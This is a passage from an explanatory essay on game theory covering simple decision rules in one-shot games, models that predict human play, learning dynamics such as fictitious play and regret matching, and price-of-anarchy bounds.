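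Equilibrium did poorly partly because Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's equilibrium player considered only pure equilibria and chose at random when there were none. When interests conflicted, 21 per cent of games with two actions per player had no pure equilibrium, as did 93 per cent of those with twenty. In games that had one, equilibrium was among the best rules on average payoff at every degree of conflict, but so was at least one simpler rule, and equilibrium still did worse than equal weighting against the worst opponent. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig left out mixed equilibria partly because a program needed more than eight hours to list all the equilibria of one game with twenty actions per player. This omission matters most when interests conflict. In a fully zero-sum game, a mixed equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, and a computer can find one quickly.

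The result also depends on the opposing policies. Only one of the ten policies plays equilibrium, so an equilibrium player is usually wrong about her opponent. Equal weighting makes no specific guess about the opponent, so it has less to get wrong. The hardness theorems don't explain the result, since a computer can find every pure equilibrium of a 20-by-20 table by checking its 400 cells. Equal weighting does need less information, since it uses only half of the numbers in the table.

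People seem to favour the rules that did well. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list eleven analyses of laboratory experiments that rank the rules by how often people appear to use them. Equal weighting came first in six and second in three, while equilibrium came second in two and never first. Under time pressure, people moved towards simpler rules, including the social maximum.

### Worst-case thinking when interests are not opposed

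The worst-case rule makes sense in zero-sum games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, asked what happens to people who use it everywhere. One of their examples is a game that looks the same to both players, so the table gives only a player's own payoff:

| Player's action | Opponent plays x | Opponent plays y | Opponent plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
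| **x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both to play y, where each earns 5. The lowest payoffs of x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so two worst-case players both choose z and earn 6 each. A worst-case player earns 4 against an equilibrium player, who earns 3. Even an opponent who knows that she will play z, and best-responds with x, earns less than she does, 7 to her 8.

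If we treat this game's payoffs as money and pair people at random, a worst-case player earns more than an equilibrium player only when at least a quarter of the population uses the worst-case rule. Below that share, equilibrium players do better because they mostly meet one another. In another of the paper's examples, where players may randomise, the worst-case rule does better whatever its share of the population. Two worst-case players earn 6.125 each, and two equilibrium players earn 5.75 each. In a mixed pair, the worst-case player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player earns 5.625.

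Outcomes like these are possible because equilibrium depends only on how a player's own actions compare with one another against each action of the opponent. Adding 3 to everything a player can earn against z changes no best response, and so no equilibrium, but she earns 3 more whenever her opponent plays z. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that for any equilibrium of any two-player game, such adjustments can produce a game in which that equilibrium gives the same payoffs as before and two worst-case players earn at least as much.

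They also show that two worst-case players can both do better than in every equilibrium only if at least one of them has three or more actions. This can't happen in a two-by-two game such as the prisoner's dilemma, which may be one reason economists tend to assume that zero-sum thinking hurts whoever does it. Among symmetric three-by-three games, neither rule does better overall. A related rule, minimax, minimizes the opponent's best possible payoff. Every equilibrium gives each player at least as much as they would get if both played minimax.

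The worst-case rule also helps in games with several equilibria. One example has two equilibria, which pay (4, 2) and (3, 5), and both players get nothing if they aim for different ones. If the four combinations of aims occur equally often, each player earns 1.75 on average, while the worst-case rule guarantees 2.

### Learning which rule pays

In *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023) propose that people learn to choose rules that suit whether their interests usually match other people's or clash with them. In their theory, a person uses the heuristic that earns her the most, after subtracting mental effort, across the games she usually meets. That heuristic may fail badly in an unusual game and still be the right one for her.

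The experiment testing the theory had 600 participants in groups of 30. Each person played 50 games with three actions, each time against a randomly chosen member of the group, and saw the result. For half of the groups, 46 of the games had a correlation of 0.9 between the two players' payoffs. In these games, a good shortcut is to find the cell where the lower of the two payoffs is highest. In the other groups' 46 games, the correlation was −0.9, and the worst-case rule is a good shortcut. The remaining four games came late in the session and were the same for everyone. Each had an action that could lead to the best joint outcome but carried a risk.

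| Game | Chose the joint action after common-interest games | Chose it after competing-interest games |
|---|---|---|
| Both can earn 8, but the action may pay 0 and another guarantees 5 | 64% | 25% |
| A prisoner's dilemma with an extra, useless action | 53% | 34% |
| Both can earn 9, but the action has the lowest average payoff | 62% | 32% |
| Both can earn 8, but each of the other actions always pays at least as much | 58% | 21% |

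People used to common interests earned more in all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma they averaged 5.52, against 4.04 for the others.

Changed expectations could explain some of this. Someone who has met thirty cooperative partners may reasonably expect another, and in the first and third games the joint action is then her best response. In the other two games, the joint action never pays more than the alternative, whatever the opponent does. People may instead have come to care about their partners' payoffs. Callaway and colleagues tried a model that combined such concern with a few steps of reasoning. It predicted choices worse than their heuristics did in the common-interest games, and about as well in the competing-interest games.

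Their own model has three kinds of heuristic. Players can judge each action by their own payoffs, look for a cell that is good for both players, or imagine the opponent's choice and respond to it. They estimated how much effort each kind takes from the first 30 treatment games, using the same figures for both groups. They then calculated which heuristics would be best in each environment and predicted play in the other 16 games. The model predicted the most common action in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for a cognitive hierarchy with noisy responses. It did almost as well as a version whose heuristics they fitted directly to each group's choices. This is good evidence that people's rules suited their environment.

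The finding is consistent with the theorem that good toolboxes of heuristics are hard to find, because the participants had to learn only one thing about their environment and the shortcuts that suited it were few and simple.

### Which models predict choices best?

Callaway and colleagues tested their model on choices they had not used to estimate it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, did the same for the standard models, using data from ten earlier experiments with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to 90% of the games and scored it by the probability it gave to people's choices in the other 10%, then repeated this with different divisions of the games.

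In 82 per cent of the games, some people took actions that no equilibrium allows, so equilibrium predictions alone would have scored zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that each player sometimes chooses at random, and estimated how often. Where a game had several equilibria, they reported the average score and the score of the one that turned out to predict best.

Equilibrium with errors still did worse than every behavioural model on eight of the ten datasets. The best model combined a few steps of reasoning with noisy responses, and it did significantly better than even the equilibrium chosen with hindsight on six datasets. Among models with only one of these two features, quantal response did better in some experiments, and level-k and the cognitive hierarchy did better in others.

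The pooled choices were about $10^{90}$ times as likely under the cognitive hierarchy as under random choice. A ratio this large can come from a small advantage on each choice, because the advantages multiply. A model that gives each observed choice 1.1 times the probability that random choice does will reach $10^{90}$ after about 2,200 choices.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also estimated that τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, is between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the value that Camerer and colleagues recommended. Taken literally, this would mean that more than half of all players choose at random. More likely, the model's level 0 includes ordinary mistakes by players who do reason, since the model has no other way to represent them.

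Zhu and colleagues made the most extensive comparison so far, using 2,416 two-by-two games. They trained a neural network on the payoffs and on how many people chose each action, without giving it any theory of games. They then scored the other models by completeness, a scale on which random choice is 0 per cent and the neural network is 100 per cent.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
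| One step of reasoning, noisy responses, risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, with noise that varies from game to game | 96% |
| The same, with depth of reasoning varying too | 97% |

To let the noise vary, they added a second kind of neural network, which estimates from a game's payoffs how erratically people will play. The complexity index that correlated with people's response times summarises these estimates. The noise in players' own replies varied more than the noise they expected from their opponents, so the difficulty of working out one's own reply seems to be what changes most from game to game. The network makes the model more flexible, but the scores come from games that were not used in training.

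Equilibrium's 22 per cent is surprisingly low, since every game in the set had a pure equilibrium and most types of game had a dominant action for at least one player. Scoring by squared error is part of the reason. A pure equilibrium predicts that everyone takes the same action. If 75 per cent of people take it, that prediction is off by 25 points, and so is a prediction of 50 per cent. Equilibrium therefore does better than predicting 50 per cent only in games where more than three-quarters of people choose the equilibrium action.

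Equilibrium does better on a measure that rewards getting the direction right. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a correlation of 0.62 between the equilibrium prediction and people's choices in the same set of games. They mainly studied how well language models predict human play. They compared 120 pairs of models, where each pair was a model trained only to continue text and the same model after further training towards answers that people approve of. In the one-shot games, the further-trained models predicted people better in about four comparisons out of five, and their predictions were closer to equilibrium. In repeated games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation and in repeated matrix games, the models without further training predicted people better in 213 comparisons, and the further-trained models did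 so in 22. The further-trained models still did better in the first round of these games, but lost their lead as the players built up a history and began to reciprocate and retaliate.

Equilibrium predicts one-shot play well in some recognisable cases. If a game has a dominant action, or can be solved by crossing out dominated actions a few times, a player who reasons that many steps makes the equilibrium choice without looking for an equilibrium. In 2001 Goeree and Holt published a set of games that people played much as equilibrium predicts, each with a small variation that people played quite differently. In one of them, the Traveler's Dilemma, people follow the equilibrium when the transfer is large and ignore it when the transfer is small. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, so it does not predict this difference. Equilibrium also did well in an experiment with senior finance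 and accounting students, and Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this unusual group may explain the result.

### The same choice by different routes

In the first table, Row picks A whether she looks for an equilibrium, thinks two steps ahead, crosses out Column's dominated actions, or just wants the 10, so a model built on any of these procedures predicts her choice correctly. This is Friedman's point about the billiard player, and it holds as long as the games stay the same. If we swap Column's payoffs for Left and Right, a level-2 player switches to C, while a best-case player still picks A.

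The name of a successful model can imply more about how people reason than the data show. A player who adds up their payoffs in each row and picks the highest total, ignoring the opponent, makes exactly the same choices as a level-1 player who forms a belief about the opponent and best-responds to it. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that their best model predicted well with parameter values that made little sense as descriptions of human reasoning, so they looked for a simpler version, which predicted even better.

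Researchers can tell some of these procedures apart by recording which payoffs people look at, using an eye-tracker or a screen that reveals each number only when the mouse points at it. *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (Alempaki, Colman and colleagues, 2019) reports from such studies that people tend to look mostly at their own payoffs or at a few striking cells, and that some never look at the opponent's payoffs. Those people can't be using level 2 or equilibrium, whatever they choose. Callaway and colleagues cite three eye-tracking studies in which people did not look at payoffs in the order expected if they predicted the opponent's action and then worked out a reply. However, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig point out that people's searches tend to match the rules their choices suggest, with more looking and comparing for more complex rules.

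Another test compares people's choices with their stated beliefs. Alempaki and colleagues gave 100 students eight games with three actions each. Before choosing, each student ranked the possible pairs of payoffs and estimated how many of ten opponents would take each action. Both answers stayed on the screen while the student chose, and the experimenters paid for accurate estimates. Only 54 per cent of choices were best responses to the students' own estimates, compared with the one in three expected from random choice.

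Concern for the opponent's payoff explains little of this gap. When Alempaki and colleagues replaced the students' own earnings with their rankings, the share rose to 57 per cent. It rose from 54 to 61 per cent among students who disliked unequal payoffs and stayed at 55 per cent among those who cared only about their own earnings. Lack of preparation doesn't explain the gap either, because another 94 students who went straight to the choice played much the same way.

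Students made mistakes less often when a mistake would lower their expected payoff by more, as quantal response models predict. This pattern would appear if they calculated expected payoffs and made errors, but also if they used a rule of thumb that usually agrees with the best response when a lot is at stake, so the experiment does not show which they did.

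## Do simple rules of adjustment lead to equilibrium, and what do they cost?

People who play the same game many times can learn what their opponents tend to do. If a simple learning rule led every group of players to a Nash equilibrium, economists could keep predicting equilibrium without assuming that anyone computes it. The two rules studied longest are fictitious play, in which players best-respond to their opponents' past play, and regret matching, in which they only become more likely to choose actions that would have done better.

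### Replying to past frequencies

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950. Each player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to them. This takes little computation because, after each round, a player with *m* actions only adds one number to each of *m* running payoff totals and picks the action with the largest total.

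In the parking game, the driver buys a ticket if the inspector has checked on more than one in five of the days so far, and the inspector checks if he has gone without a ticket on more than one in four. Suppose that each repeats the previous day's action when the other's rate is exactly at the threshold, and that on day 1 he buys a ticket and she checks. She stops checking on day 2, because he has always bought a ticket. He keeps buying tickets through day 6, when her rate has fallen to one in six, and stops on day 7. By the end of day 9 he has gone without a ticket on three days in nine, so she starts checking again on day 10. He starts buying tickets again on day 12, but she keeps checking through day 21, when his rate has dropped to five in 21. Her rate peaks each time she stops checking, and the table shows the first three peaks.

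| After day | Days with a check | Days without a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 62% | 24% |
| 105 | 34% | 25% |
| 237 | 28% | 25% |
| Equilibrium | 20% | 25% |

The frequencies of the players' actions approach the equilibrium, but their daily behaviour does not resemble it. From day 22 to day 66, the passenger buys a ticket every day and the inspector never checks.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Koichi Miyasawa proved the same in 1961 for two-player games with two actions each, apart from some games with ties, as *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) recounts. With three actions each, they can fail to do so. In an example by Lloyd Shapley, Ann and Bob each pick one of three points on a circle. Ann earns 1 if she picks the same point as Bob, and Bob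 earns 1 if he picks the point after Ann's. Bob moves ahead, Ann catches up, and the cycle repeats. Each player must wait longer each time before the frequencies justify a move, so the frequencies never settle.

Even when fictitious play converges to equilibrium, it can be extremely slow. Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium as the total the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's frequencies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that in zero-sum games this gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after *t* rounds, so that 100 times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted this with a game of ten actions per player, in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then gave a computer-checked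 proof that, for any whole number *k* of at least 2, there is a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. In the game with 76 actions, *k* is 8, so making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds. A computer can solve such a game quickly by linear programming, so the slowness comes from the rule, not from the difficulty of the problem.

Fictitious play also converges in potential games, but according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), it can take exponentially long.

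### Switching in proportion to regret

A player's regret is how much more she would have earned on average by always playing one fixed alternative, if the others had done exactly what they did. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published in 2000, proposed a rule that uses a finer version of this idea, with a separate figure for each pair of actions. Suppose a player last chose action *j*. For each alternative *k*, she looks back at the rounds in which she played *j* and asks how much more *k* would have earned in them. She adds up the differences and divides by the number of all rounds so far:

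$$D_t(j,k)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau\le t:\ s_\tau=j}\big[u(k,\text{others' moves in round }\tau)-u(j,\text{others' moves in round }\tau)\big].$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the action she took in round τ and *u* is her payoff. If $D_t(j,k)$ is positive, she switches to *k* in the next round with probability $D_t(j,k)/\mu$. The constant μ is large enough to leave some chance of repeating *j*. If $D_t(j,k)$ is not positive for any alternative *k*, she repeats *j* for certain.

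Suppose that Ann and Bob meet every week and each either gives way or insists. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob gives way | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player prefers to insist if the other gives way, and to give way if the other insists. Suppose μ is 4 and both insist in the first week. Each would have earned 2 by giving way, so each has a regret of 2 and switches with probability 2/4. The table shows one way the game might continue.

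| Week | Ann | Bob | Ann's chance of switching next | Bob's chance of switching next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insists | Insists | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Gives way | Insists | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | Gives way | Gives way | 0 | 1/12 |
| 4 | Gives way | Gives way | 0 | 1/8 |
| 5 | Gives way | Insists | 0 | 0 |

After week 2, Bob has insisted twice. Giving way would have earned him 2 more in the first week and 1 less in the second, so his regret is (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 and his chance of switching is 1/8. After week 5, the gains and losses from giving way cancel out. Neither player then has a reason to switch, so they stay for ever in an equilibrium where Bob earns 7 a week and Ann earns 2.

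To follow this rule, a player must know her own payoffs and see what the others do. With 20 actions, she must keep 380 running averages. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a version for a player who sees only her own payoffs and does not know the game.

The chance of staying put can keep players from switching in step forever. For example, two friends who want to meet might each choose a different one of two cafés. If each always switched when the other café looked better, they would swap places every day and never meet. If each sometimes stayed, they would eventually end up at the same café.

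### Correlated equilibrium

Regret matching leads to a broad kind of equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, but not always to a Nash equilibrium, which is a special case. Suppose a referee draws one of three outcomes with equal probability: both give way, only Ann gives way, or only Bob does. The referee privately tells each player only what that player should do. If Ann hears "insist", she knows that Bob will give way, so she does better to obey, earning 7 instead of 6. If she hears "give way", Bob is equally likely to give way or insist, so obeying earns her 4 on average and insisting earns 3.5. Bob is in the same position, so both do best to obey, and each earns 5 on average. Their total of 10 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium of this game. They earn a total of 9 in either pure equilibrium and about 9.3 in the mixed one.

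A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution ψ over combinations of actions in which no player gains by disobeying any instruction. For each player *i* and every pair of actions *j* and *k*,

$$\sum_{s:\ s_i=j}\psi(s)\,\big[u_i(k,s_{-i})-u_i(j,s_{-i})\big]\le 0,$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, with the players' choices independent of one another. The conditions are linear in ψ, so a computer can find a correlated equilibrium by linear programming in polynomial time when the payoff table is written out. This avoids the search over sets of actions that makes a Nash equilibrium hard to find.

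If we replace ψ(*s*) by the share of past rounds in which the players chose the combination *s*, the left-hand side becomes $D_t(j,k)$. The frequencies of past play therefore form a correlated equilibrium if and only if no player has a positive regret for any pair of actions. The players don't need a referee, because they all base their moves on the same history.

It remains to show that the regrets shrink. The argument is easiest for a player with two actions. Let *a* be her regret for having played the first instead of the second, and *b* the reverse. Suppose she plays them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ such that $q_1a=q_2b$, so that she would be as likely to leave one action as the other. Let *g* be what the second action will earn above the first in the next round, which she cannot know. On average, the round adds $q_1g$ to the first regret's running total and $-q_2g$ to the second's.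 Weighting these additions by the current regrets gives

$$a\,q_1g-b\,q_2g=0,$$

whatever the opponents do. If we think of the two totals as the coordinates of a walker, each step is on average at right angles to the walker's direction from the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the distance then grows by at most a constant each round, so the distance grows only like $\sqrt{t}$. Dividing by *t* to get averages, the regrets shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

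Regret matching does not require calculating $q_1$ and $q_2$. After many rounds, the regrets change very little from one round to the next, so a player who leaves the first action with probability *a*/μ and the second with probability *b*/μ divides her time over a long stretch in nearly the proportions $q_1$ and $q_2$. Hart and Mas-Colell used this to prove that if every player follows the rule, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1.

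The frequencies approach the set but may not converge to a point in it. If they ever stayed inside the set, all regrets would be zero and nobody would switch again, so play would have settled on a pure Nash equilibrium. In a game with no pure Nash equilibrium, the frequencies must therefore keep leaving the set, by ever smaller amounts. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) simulated matching pennies and found that even over windows of 200 rounds, the frequencies spent long periods away from equilibrium.

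Players who eliminate only the simpler kind of regret, that of not having always played one particular action, reach a still larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria. In these, a player does at least as well by following the referee's instruction as by committing to one action before hearing it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that many standard learning algorithms eliminate this kind of regret, although they were not designed for games.

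### Opponents who know the rule

A player who follows a known rule may be predictable. Fictitious play is the worst case because it involves no randomness. In matching pennies, an opponent who keeps the same counts can work out the player's next move and win every round. Against the same sequence of opponent's moves, the player would have won at least half the rounds by always showing the better of the two sides.

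A player who uses regret matching chooses at random but usually repeats her last move. In matching pennies, an opponent who always plays the winning reply to that move will win most rounds, and the player's regrets will stay positive. Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledge that opponents who know the rule can exploit it this way, and regard them as outside a theory of simple adaptive behaviour. This limit is reasonable for a model of a crowd of commuters, but less so for a model of a firm facing one large competitor.

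A player can make her regrets vanish, whatever the others do, by using the probabilities from the proof. With *m* actions, she then has to solve *m* linear equations in every round, which is easy for a computer but not for most people. If she only wants to eliminate her regret for not having always played some fixed action, she can choose each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. In a zero-sum game, this guarantees her in the long run at least the average payoff that an equilibrium strategy would.

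Outside zero-sum games, having no regret protects a player less than one might expect. Suppose that the inspector uses fictitious play and the driver knows it. If he skips payment every fourth day and no more often, she never has a reason to check, and he loses an average of €1.50 a day instead of the €2 he loses in equilibrium. She earns nothing, but she has no regret, because checking every day would also have earned her nothing.

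A player without regret can also miss a large gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives at least 1 point more than cooperating in any round, whatever the opponent does. A player whose regret vanishes must therefore cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds. If the opponent plays tit for tat, she ends up with about 1 point per round, while she could get 3 by always cooperating. Regret does not measure this loss, because it is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, even though those moves are replies to hers.

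### Why no rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game

Fictitious play and regret matching have in common that a player adjusts without using the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled, and prove that a large class of them must fail. Their theorem covers rules in which:

- each player's mixed strategy changes continuously over time, in a direction and at a speed that depend only on everybody's current strategies and on her own payoffs;
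- this dependence is smooth and involves no randomness and no memory of the past;
- the equilibrium is stable, in the sense that small departures from it die out at an exponential rate.

No such rule leads to the Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. Knowing that the game is close to a particular one does not solve this, because around some games every neighbourhood, however small, contains a game where the rule fails.

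The proof uses a game by James Jordan, in which three players each choose one of two actions and each wants to differ from the next player in the circle. In equilibrium, all three randomise evenly. If the third player's payoffs change slightly, the first player's equilibrium probability changes too, because it has to keep the third player indifferent, while the other two probabilities stay at one half. The first player must stand still at this new equilibrium. Her own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule she must also stand still at that point in the original game. The same argument applies to each player, so near the original equilibrium, no player's movement depends on her own probability when the other two are at one half.

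That makes stability impossible. If the rule were stable, a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium would shrink to a point. The rate at which the cloud's volume shrinks is the sum of three terms, each measuring how strongly one player's own probability pulls her back toward equilibrium. All three are zero, so the volume doesn't shrink.

The theorem no longer applies if one of its conditions is dropped. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, found that players who experiment at random and remember only the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. In one such rule, a player repeats her action if nobody changed actions over the last two rounds and hers is a best response, and otherwise picks at random. The satisficing adjustment process works in much the same way. Uncoupled rules also lead to equilibrium in zero-sum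 games and some others, but a player who knows that a game is zero-sum in effect knows her opponent's payoffs.

#### How long the search takes

Random search tries combinations of actions until it finds an equilibrium, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that no uncoupled procedure can avoid exponential growth in general. They showed that the number of bits the players must exchange grows exponentially, even if each player can do unlimited computation.

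Suppose that *n* players, each with two actions, are split into two teams, and each team has a private list of combinations of all the players' actions. If the combination played is on a team's list, each member earns 2. If it is not, two members of the team play matching pennies for a smaller prize, so one of them always wants to switch. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some combination is on both lists. In the worst case, the teams must exchange $2^n$ bits, one for each possible combination, to find out whether their lists share an entry. With 30 players, that is over a billion bits, and the players' actions reveal at most 30 bits per round, so they need at least 35 million rounds.

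The size of the game alone does not explain this, even though each player's payoffs fill a table with $2^n$ entries. Hart and Mansour show that the same players can reach a correlated equilibrium after exchanging a number of bits that is only polynomial in *n* and in the length of the payoffs.

Their results left open whether players could come close to an equilibrium more quickly. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that, for some fixed ε, players with two actions each need a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to reach an ε-equilibrium, even if a small fraction of them may do anything. With two players and *N* actions each, the number of rounds grows at least like a fixed power of *N*. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that this lower bound was later raised to almost $N^2$ bits,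 so in the worst case the players may have to reveal nearly as much information as their payoff tables contain. If an ε of about 0.38 is good enough, the number of bits grows only like a power of log *N*.

Unlike the PPAD results, these bounds don't depend on unproved conjectures. They strengthen Jain's remark about the laptop and the market, because they apply even to traders with unlimited computing power, as long as none of them knows the others' payoffs. They are still worst-case results for games built to be difficult.

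#### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

A rule that does use the other players' payoffs faces a different obstacle. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers continuous rules, without randomness, that move players from their current mixed strategies to the next and leave them in place at any Nash equilibrium. A rule counts as convergent if some measure of distance falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, and is the same at any two equilibria connected through other equilibria. The paper gives a game with three actions per player for which no such rule converges.

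The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. A convergent rule would gradually shrink the whole space of strategies, which has no holes, onto that loop. No continuous process can do this, for the same reason that a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing it.

Loops of equilibria are rare, because a tiny change in the payoffs usually breaks them. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and a convergent rule exists. The players pick one equilibrium and move towards it in a straight line, slowing to a stop if they meet another on the way. But they must compute the equilibrium before they start. An earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), also shows that in some games, not all of them rare, no rule converges to the ε-equilibria for ε up to about 0.09. This result assumes that players stay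 at every approximate equilibrium, which is a strong assumption when they could still gain by moving.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, suspect that the real obstacle is the difficulty of computing each step. They conjecture that if a rule with easy steps led to an equilibrium in every game, PPAD would equal P. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not prove this, because a rule might have easy steps but take exponentially many of them. The conjecture is true for the straight-line rule. One step gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and they show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. If the step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would therefore be easy too.

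### When learning is too hard

Regret matching takes little computation if a player can list her actions. A bidder in many simultaneous auctions can't, because the number of possible sets of bids grows exponentially with the number of items. In *Learning in Auctions*, Constantinos Daskalakis and Vasilis Syrgkanis study a bidder who wants only one of *m* items, values them all equally, and bids in the same second-price auctions round after round. They prove that no polynomial-time rule can guarantee that her regret vanishes at a reasonable speed, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

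The proof shows that a successful learner could be used to solve hard problems. Suppose the rivals' bids are drawn at random each round from a list against which the highest average profit of any fixed bid is NP-hard to approximate. If the learner's regret vanishes, her average profit is eventually at least that of the best fixed bid. It cannot be much higher, because each draw is independent of the past and she cannot foresee it. Her average profit therefore approximates the number that is hard to compute. The same argument applies whenever a best response to a known list of situations is hard to approximate, so learning from experience does not avoid that kind of hardness.

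Daskalakis and Syrgkanis propose a weaker aim, no envy. A bidder has no envy if she earns at least as much on average as she would by buying any fixed bundle of items in every round at its average price. The traveller who values a hotel room at 7 would earn 3 on average by buying the same room every night. If she earns 3, she has no envy, but she still has a regret of 0.25 because she would earn 3.25 by bidding 4 for both rooms.

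The traveller can achieve this aim. In each round, she takes the past prices of each room, adds one randomly invented price to the record, and bids her full value for the room with the lowest average price. The invented price keeps rivals from predicting her choice exactly. If her values are more complicated, she needs a quick way to find her favourite bundle at given prices. The method works for a broad class of values under which items are worth no more together than separately, and her shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over *T* rounds.

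If all bidders learn in this way, the total value they place on the items they win is at least half of the greatest possible total, apart from an error that vanishes over time. But even finding a favourite bundle can be NP-hard, as with the broadcasting licences that reach overlapping sets of towns. For values of that kind, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis give a polynomial-time method that guarantees about 32 per cent of the greatest possible total.

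### What the group loses

Players who follow these rules may never settle on an equilibrium, but that need not make the group worse off. The usual measure of inefficiency is the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost possible. An example with three people arranged in a circle shows how large this ratio can get. Each person owns a red server and a blue one, and the delay on a server equals the number of people who use it. Each person can run a job either on her own two servers or on the other two people's red servers plus the next person's blue server.

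If everyone stays at home, each person has a delay of 1 + 1 = 2, for a total of 6. If everyone goes abroad, each red server has two users and each blue server has one, so each person has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. Anyone who returned home would be the third user of her red server and the second user of her blue one, so her delay would still be 3 + 2 = 5. Everyone going abroad is therefore an equilibrium, and its total delay is 2.5 times the minimum.

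The ratio cannot be higher than this in any congestion game whose delays rise in a straight line with the number of users. The proof is an instance of what Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls smoothness. Let $C_i(s)$ be player *i*'s cost when the players choose *s*, and let $C(s)$ be the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if for any two combinations of choices *s* and *s\**,

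$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\le \lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,C(s).$$

The left-hand side adds up what each player would pay if she alone switched from *s* to her part of *s\**. (This μ has nothing to do with the constant in regret matching.) Suppose that *s* is a Nash equilibrium and *s\** has the lowest total cost. No player gains by switching alone, so $C(s)$ is at most the left-hand side. Hence $C(s)\le\lambda C(s^*)+\mu C(s)$, and if μ is below 1,

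$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)}\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}.$$

In a congestion game with straight-line delays, take a road with *z* users in *s* and *y* users in *s\**, whose delay equals its number of users. If one of the *y* users switches to the road while everyone else stays put, her delay is at most *z* + 1, so the road adds at most *y*(*z* + 1) to the left-hand side. For whole numbers *y* and *z*, this is at most $\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2$. The road's total cost is $y^2$ in *s\** and $z^2$ in *s*, so adding up the roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The inequality still holds if we multiply a road's delay by a constant or add a fixed delay. The bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5, which the six servers reach.

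The argument uses equilibrium only to claim that no player gains by switching to one fixed alternative. Players without regret satisfy the same condition on average. Over *T* rounds, the total cost is at most the sum of what each player's cost would have been had she alone always played her part of *s\**, plus the players' total regret. Applying smoothness in every round and dividing by *T* gives an average cost of at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum, plus an error that vanishes as the average regrets do. Drivers who only learn from experience therefore have the same guarantee as drivers in equilibrium, up to this error, even where a pure equilibrium would be PLS-complete to find. Their routes may keep changing, so an economist can bound the total delay even if she cannot predict the traffic on any road.

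The argument also covers players who are a little careless. Suppose that each player stops adjusting once her cost is within a factor 1 + ε of the lowest she could get by switching alone. Then $C(s)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,[\lambda C(s^*)+\mu C(s)]$, which gives

$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)}\le\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{1-(1+\varepsilon)\mu},$$

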